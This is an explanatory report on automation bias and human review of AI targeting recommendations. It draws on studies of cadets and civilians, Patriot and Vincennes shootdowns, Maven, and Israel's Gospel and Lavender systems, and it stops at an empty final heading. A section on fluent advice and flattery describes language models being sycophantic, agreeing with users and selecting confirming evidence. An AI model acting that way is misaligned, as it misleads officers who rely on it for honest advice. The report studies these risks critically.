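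Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures under a time limit, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of how the adviser was described.

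The main finding was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of switching, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers measured background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the result as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

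The results support only part of that story. The 20%, 25% and 16% include switches after both good and bad advice, so they show who relied on the AI most but not whether anyone relied on it too much. A person who rarely switches may judge advice well or may just be stubborn. The peak was also close to the average person's score, so the "little knowledge" was a fairly ordinary amount. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short course could bring beginners to the overconfident peak without taking them past it. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

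The description of the adviser also mattered. When people were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, they switched their answers most often for the human analyst. When they were told it had not, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than a half-trained analyst.

### The West Point cadets

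In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 45% completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

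The study measured automation bias by counting cases in which a participant gave the right answer, received wrong advice from the AI and switched to the wrong answer. It used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. In the harder rounds, one of these features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
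|---|---|---|
| All such rounds, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Person followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted rate, only where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two percentages for each group have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double when only the rounds with wrong advice are counted. The last row is limited to those rounds and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It is the better guide to how people respond to bad advice, which the cadets followed about one time in twelve and the civilians more than one time in six.

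That denominator still includes people whom wrong advice could not have misled because their first answer was already wrong. For example, someone who first identified a friendly aircraft as an enemy had no correct answer to abandon when the AI made the same mistake. During practice, 77% of the cadets' answers and 52% of the civilians' were correct. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about 10% of their correct answers and the civilians about 35%. The true figures could differ because people may have improved after practice or done worse under time pressure.

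The civilians' practice score also suggests that they may not have been biased, because 52% is barely better than chance in a task with two possible answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a supposedly well-tested algorithm, and the civilians could not know that the advice would often be wrong. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

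### Did nearly half of them reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they count when a person fails to follow correct advice. Aversion can be as deadly as automation bias, and the researchers cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected a correct computer identification before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In the experiment, aversion rates were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. The researchers conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

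Those rates cannot all represent people who rejected advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and the reported aversion count is 229. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 rounds. But they answered 77% correctly during practice. The count therefore almost certainly includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had no reason to switch.

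A rough correction gives a much smaller number of refusals. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, they would have begun with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds. They switched to the right answer in about 29, which leaves about 30 real refusals, or 6% of all 516 rounds. That is about one and a half times the 20 cases of following bad advice, rather than eleven times. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer.

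### What made the cadets different?

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. One finding supports this explanation. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was human or machine made little difference. Civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Considering a system's test record is a good habit, but it protects people only if the record is accurate. In this experiment it was not, because the advisers with extensive testing were wrong just as often as those still in testing.

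Another finding counts against the explanation. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on background in AI, but that background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as their skill at the task or how the academy selects them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person still knew little about AI. Their reply is reasonable for the task itself but less so for people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice. In addition, the cadets came from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

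The survey's conditions also differed greatly from those in a command post. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, with only a tiny bonus at stake. Earlier research associates over-reliance with doing other work at the same time and with complacency after a long run of good advice, and the cadets experienced neither. The design could not measure errors of omission. The participants were students with perhaps twenty years of service ahead of them, so the results may not apply to sergeants or colonels. The study is good evidence that future officers need not be more gullible than civilians of the same age, but its 8.3% figure is not a sound basis for predicting how often a targeting staff would accept a bad nomination.

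### When the reviewer cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference in a simulated drone war. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

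The robot's opinions were random, so they contained no information. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They also reversed their decision about whether to fire in 62% of these cases. When the robot agreed, people who kept their first answer became about 16% more confident.

Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Participants who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. So whether a reviewer can check the advice may matter as much as who the reviewer is. An analyst who can replay the drone video is roughly in the cadets' position, while an approver who sees a red symbol and a recommended weapon is closer to Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues say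 that they were not trying to model real targeting procedures, so the comparison suggests which reviewers are more likely to defer, but not how often they would.

Advice can shift moral judgements as well as factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets). They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets moved toward this recommendation, whether it came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21).

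The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result raises a concern about leaving the facts to software and the weighing of lives to people, since a recommended course of action usually includes an implicit judgement about both.

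### Fluent advice and flattery

Language models can put a recommendation into persuasive prose. Thunderforge, one of the American military projects that Drinkall lists, is a planning system for the Indo-Pacific and European commands that is supposed to draft operational plans and orders. A draft plan includes reasons for what it recommends, unlike a yellow box on a video, which comes with only a label and a score.

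Explaining a recommendation does not necessarily help people spot mistakes in it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Teams did no better with the explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

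The content of the advice still matters more than its style. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood disorders but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. The benefit shrank markedly when the models gave biased answers, and further reasoning by the models did not restore it. If the same applied to intelligence work, the quality of a model's advice would affect junior analysts most, for better or worse.

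Chatbots, unlike older systems, can also show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Sycophancy shifts the model's answer towards the person's view, the reverse of ordinary automation bias. Suppose an intelligence officer already suspects that the warehouse stores rockets and asks a model whether it does. If the model agrees with him 95% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2. That agreement raises the chance that he is right from 50% to only 54%, but he may feel that he now has a second opinion.

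*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats the problem as one of selective evidence. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, using examples from a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that fit the user's guess rather than examples drawn from the true rule. People who received the sycophantic examples discovered the rule less often and became more confident, while random examples gave people a chance to see that their guess was too narrow. In the warehouse case, the model might accurately list every military lorry that called at the building but leave out the bread vans.

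*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more reassuring experiment. The model's language was measurably sycophantic, but on average, talking to it made people more confident, and more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It also made people's choices more alike, although a more sycophantic version had less of this effect. The two findings are compatible because a model that flatters its users may still provide information they lack, so its advice can help on average while doing little to correct a theory they already favour. An officer who asks for evidence to support a suspicion is probably at greater risk of being misled than one who asks an open question.

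Users may not complain when a model agrees with them too readily, because they tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted models that validated them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave a deliberately objective version of a chatbot an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, which was already fairly sycophantic. Feedback from soldiers helped improve Maven's detectors, because a soldier can see when a box is in the wrong place. Such feedback could make a language model worse if soldiers reward it for agreeing with them.

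None of these sycophancy experiments involved targeting staff. A military model may behave differently from a public chatbot, depending on how its developers trained and instructed it.

### What does a reviewer add?

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A good reviewer should reject as many of those 100 as possible while still approving most of the 900 correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that any test of people who supervise AI has to measure both abilities together. The table compares three invented reviewers with having no reviewer.

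| Reviewer | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Total approved | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) |
| Passive | 20 | 18 | 962 | 80 (8.3%) |
| Distrustful | 80 | 720 | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The passive reviewer refuses 38 recommendations, and a commander could cite those refusals as proof that a human is in control. But 8.3% of the recommendations she approves are wrong, only slightly better than the 10% without review. The distrustful reviewer catches as many bad recommendations as the careful one, but only because he refuses 80% of all recommendations. Of those he approves, 10% are wrong, the same as without review.

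Compared with the passive reviewer, the careful one prevents 60 more wrong approvals but also blocks 72 more correct recommendations. If the blocked targets are buildings, staff can gather more evidence and resubmit them, but if they are moving rocket launchers, some will escape and fire. More than half of the careful reviewer's 170 refusals are mistaken, so a commander who looked only at the refusals might conclude that she was obstructive, even though she cuts wrong approvals from 100 to 20.

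Adding a second passive reviewer gives limited protection. If each reviewer independently catches 20% of errors, 64 out of 100 wrong recommendations still get through. If the second approves everything the first has passed, 80 get through. Skitka's study of student pairs suggests that real colleagues may be closer to the second case.

Better software can also make the final result worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of 100 wrong recommendations and approves the other 20. An update then halves the number of wrong recommendations to 50, but she comes to trust the software so much that she catches only 20% of them and approves 40. If she still caught 60%, she would approve 20, the same number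 as before the update. No published experiment shows how much less vigilant real targeting staff become as their software improves.

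## How do speed and volume change what a reviewer can check?

A reviewer can also miss an error because she has no time to look for it. Suppose the analyst in the warehouse case is very sceptical of her software. To discover that the second report on the building is a copy of the first, she has to open both and compare their sources, which might take six minutes. Replaying the drone video might take another two, and checking the date of the database entry one more. If she has 90 seconds for each recommendation, she can only check the date, so she will forward the copied report despite her scepticism.

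The experiments on students suggest that training can reduce automation bias somewhat, but it can't make nine minutes of checks fit into 90 seconds. Completing the checks requires more staff, fewer recommendations or a later deadline. Time pressure and automation bias can also make each other worse. A reviewer in a hurry needs a shortcut, and the easiest one is to trust the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that short decision times and automation bias together turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

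### How long does each recommendation get?

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours. A single approver working the full 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. If 20 reviewers were on duty throughout and divided the work, each recommendation would get about 29 minutes of one person's time.

| Recommendations | One approver | 20 reviewers on duty throughout | 20 reviewers split into three shifts |
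|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a day | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 1,000 in a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |

If a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock have about 29 minutes for each. Keeping 20 people on duty at all times takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer must all check every recommendation, they have to share those 29 minutes. Recommendations also tend to come in bursts. If half of the day's 1,000 arrive within four hours, the 20 reviewers have about ten minutes for each during that period.

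Average time per target can greatly understate the time spent on targets prepared in advance, because staff may have studied a building for months before anyone ordered the strike. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, but dividing 24 hours by that number does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. The result is a better guide to how much time was available for a last look, when someone should check whether the building's use has changed.

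The bottom row of the table comes from Probasco's report that army leaders hope MSS will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Many units would presumably share the work, so each decision might get more time than the table shows. For weapons that attack autonomously, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds, with exceptions for urgent defence. A reviewer might be able to stop an obvious mistake in five seconds, but would not have time to open a report.

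### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Supporters of Maven often cite a comparison from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, a cell many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff.

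Probasco did not measure this herself. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She does not define "match", which could refer to the number of targets, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. Speed or output seems most likely, because the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project by the efficiency of its targeting. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that the time needed to pass targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute, but this does not show whether anyone made better decisions with the data.

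The two headcounts may not be comparable either. The 20 people sat in the cell, whereas the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported a cell. The corps had support too, including Palantir engineers who worked beside the soldiers and people elsewhere who built the detection models. The corps's exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war.

People have since repeated the comparison without these details. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist said he had seen statistics showing 20 people doing targeting work that normally took 2,000 intelligence officers, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The exercises are reasonable evidence that the software saves a lot of labour, but not that 20 people with MSS make as few mistakes as 2,000 without it.

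### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Public evidence is much better for two older systems, because official investigators reconstructed what their crews saw and did. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their missile killed the Tornado's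 pilot and navigator.

Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them.

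The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules and found no negligence.

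On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how this happened. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading for it. Each report increased confidence in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. As with the copied report on the warehouse, the agreement was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

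The crews also faced a severe version of the false-alarm problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. American Patriot units mistakenly fired on only two of those flights, but they fired on just 11 targets in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

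In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. The army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors and never tested whether they could. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, compared with the British figure of a minute. The two figures may start from different moments, but either would have left the crew little chance to seek another opinion.

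### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The cruiser had Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis collected accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, which people had to do. The crew overrode a correct altitude reading. The official inquiry therefore contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew rejected a correct computer identification.

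The main events took 11 minutes (times are GMT):

- **06:43:** The Vincennes opens fire on Iranian gunboats.
- **06:47:** Iran Air Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also uses. The ship's radar detects it 47 nautical miles away.
- **06:50:** An operator picks up a brief IFF signal that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters, and word spreads that the aircraft is an F-14. The signal may really have come from a military aircraft on the ground.
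- **06:51:** At 28 miles, the ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Nobody answers its radio warnings.
- **06:52:** The aircraft reaches 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. Captain Will Rogers holds fire, partly because the ship has detected no military radar signals from it.
- **06:53:** With the aircraft about 15 miles away, another American warship, the USS Sides, gives it a last warning. Soon afterwards, a petty officer on the Vincennes reports that the aircraft is descending.
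- **06:54:** Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had been climbing ever since take-off. About 290 people were on board, and none survived.

The petty officer's own console would have shown a steady climb. A medical team brought in by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives facts that do not fit it. The officer advising Rogers passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he had had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to check it had to read a smaller display.

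Rogers had known about the possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. He was also fighting the gunboats, with one of his guns out of action and the ship turning hard at high speed. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both thought Rogers had acted properly on the information he had.

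People made the final decision in all three shootings. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from their computer, while the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct measurement from theirs. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have made the Vincennes petty officer believe his console. The opposite advice might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews had already learned to trust their computer more.

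Lack of time does not fully explain the Vincennes shootdown. A glance at a console takes a second or two, and the crew had time for that but, under pressure, were attending to other things. The 86 seconds in the earlier illustration is therefore the most time an approver could spend checking, and the real time could be much shorter. But these crews all believed they were about to be attacked. An approver considering a strike on a warehouse can usually wait, unless a commander has set a quota or a deadline.

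Some of the same pressures still exist. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, and reports that deployments there strained ships' combat information centres.

### How faster software can reduce checking

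Speeding up every step except review makes review the bottleneck. CSIS, drawing on Manson's book, cites an anonymous NGA official who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Suppose a nomination used to take ten hours, including half an hour of human review, and software now does everything except the review fifty times faster. The other nine and a half hours shrink to about 11 minutes. Review rises from 5% of the total time to more than 70%, so a commander who wants more speed has little else to cut.

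Faster nomination can also raise the number of targets that commanders expect. Sandboxx writes that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. When analysts found three targets a day, a lawyer could reasonably spend a morning reviewing one of them. With 1,000 on the list and aircraft waiting, the same review can seem to delay operations, and the lawyer can feel pressure to be less careful even if nobody orders her to be. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that armed forces adapt their doctrine to the capabilities they have, so a pace that began as an experiment can become what every headquarters plans for.

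If the force also cuts staff because the software needs fewer of them, it may lose people who would have noticed mistakes. Crist concluded that the Vincennes lost a double check on the reports reaching its captain in a similar way, though without any cut in numbers. Rogers, the captain, had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in that man's usual post. In a targeting cell, an analyst who spends her day retyping coordinates might notice that one of them is a school, even if the retyping looks like a waste of her time.

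The people who remain may also lose skills they no longer practise. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training for the Patriot officers who control engagements had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Both training choices and automation contributed to this loss. Hawley found that automation had gradually turned operators into supervisors, while the army kept teaching them routine drills and often put inexperienced people in key posts.

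Supervising a mostly automatic system can take more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise the unusual cases that the software gets wrong. A human override is of limited use if the operator has rarely had to make that judgement unaided. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. But when the army tested upgraded software in 2006, Hawley's team found that training had fallen short and that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

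### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people always made the final decision to strike. If a rocket launcher leaves a warehouse and approval to strike it takes an hour, it may fire at a town and be under cover again before anyone can stop it. According to Sandboxx, F-16 pilot Heather Penney said that in past wars in the Middle East aircraft sometimes circled for hours waiting for permission to attack. If the enemy shoots down the drone tracking a target during such a wait, the search may have to start again.

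The Patriot and Vincennes cases also support this side. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles hurt anyone. A slower system might have spared the three airmen but let a missile through. Rogers knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, and the military had since made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

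Speed matters much less when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. A fast procedure for launchers and a slower one for warehouses would therefore make sense, but a shared queue and a single measure of output could lead staff to treat both kinds of target alike.

Supporters also argue that automation gives people more time to think. CSIS claims that MSS can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour, though it cites no test of this. Cukor's estimate that his people spent 97% of their time gathering data shows how it could be true. At that rate, an analyst who works on a target for an hour spends about 58 minutes gathering data and two minutes analysing it. If software cut the gathering to ten minutes, she could spend 50 minutes on analysis, 25 times as long as before. Or she could still spend two minutes analysing each target and get through five targets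 an hour.

The amount of human analysis also depends on the size of the staff. If 2,000 people spend 3% of their time on analysis, they do as much of it as 60 people doing it full time. Twenty people who never had to gather data would do only a third as much, but 100 could give the same number of targets more thought than the 2,000 did. This comparison is rough, because Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell and the software now does some of the analysis itself.

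## What did Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza show?

In October 2023, the Israeli army had to choose between giving targets more thought and approving more of them. On 7 October, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours later, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets rather than 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

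The Israeli army had software called Gospel for finding more targets. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, quotes Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, who had said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, whereas Gospel produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

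### Buildings and people

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. It draws on hundreds of algorithms that search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. Dwoskin describes one that looked through thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the army's "target bank".

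The sites that Gospel reportedly proposes as targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas (Human Rights Watch, 2024). If the software proposes a civilian tower for that purpose, better accuracy would not protect the tower, because the software is already doing what its users want.

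Abraham (2024), who revealed the Lavender system in the investigation *‘Lavender’*, reports that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data about people the army already considers militants, and it learns which traits they share. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those people. The data doesn't label anyone as a civilian, so the developers can't count false alarms unless someone checks people by hand. Traits that could raise a score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address, though bombing makes many civilians change both.

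Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of potential targets and alerts the army when one of these people reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function, but could not document when and where the army used any of these systems.

### What six officers alleged

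Abraham wrote his investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generates targets. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them. The investigation supports some of the officers' main claims better than others.

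| Claim | Who made it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Four officers | This was a peak, and the number moved with the threshold |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | B., a senior officer, and others | The figure came from a hand check of several hundred people |
| Reviewers spent 20 seconds on a target | B. alone | He meant one check on junior targets, before a separate estimate of civilian harm |
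| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two officers, one for each figure | B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then five, then higher again |
| The army allowed more than 100 for a senior commander | Several officers | These were decisions about particular strikes |

Before the war, according to Abraham, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built a case against each one. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing, of any rank, a target. About two weeks later, it let officers act on Lavender's list without examining the evidence behind each name. To confirm a junior target's identity, they only had to check that the person was a man, which B. says he could usually tell from a voice.

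The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior members lasted. One, E., said the army stopped it after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending just as the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's list. Another said the army was tracking everyone on the list a few weeks into the war. It is therefore unclear how many people died after a 20-second check.

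B. also defended the system because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost somebody. Grief and anger are good reasons to check a soldier's judgment of who is a militant. But the same officers say the mood was vengeful when their commanders set the limits on civilian deaths, and Lavender's scores could not correct for that.

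### The army's reply

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people whom the army may attack. The military's rules require an analyst to examine each case independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide on the strike. The commander must weigh civilian harm for each strike separately rather than by category.

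Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what the officers said. They claimed that the people who approved Lavender's output added almost nothing, not that Lavender launched attacks by itself. The IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The two accounts conflict most over the limits on civilian harm, because the officers described a fixed allowance for every junior target, which the IDF says its procedures forbid.

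The word "database" also leaves out the scoring that the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described before the war. In a private lecture in February 2023, of which Abraham obtained footage, he described a program that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. A database can contain such scores, so the word does not show how analysts used them. The military has also changed how it describes Gospel. In December 2023, it said it was using AI to select many targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

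### Seconds or hours?

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. She reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

Kahn and colleagues rely on her article in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They consider it "likely incorrect" that reviewers had only seconds to decide, and they think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. On this reading, officers were following their commanders' rules, and automation bias was not the main problem.

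The article supports the part about commanders better than the part about time. Dwoskin also reports that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier told her that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. Three minutes to five hours may well describe the normal procedure, with B.'s 20 seconds as an exception for junior targets.

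Staffing alone does not explain the 20-second reviews, which look more like a decision that junior targets did not deserve the effort. If 300 soldiers worked eight hours a day for three weeks reviewing only people, they could spend about 80 minutes on each of 37,000. The real figure would be much lower because they also had thousands of buildings to review. One of Abraham's sources said that in war you do not want to invest time in a junior militant and have to accept the margin of error.

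### Later testimony and inquiries

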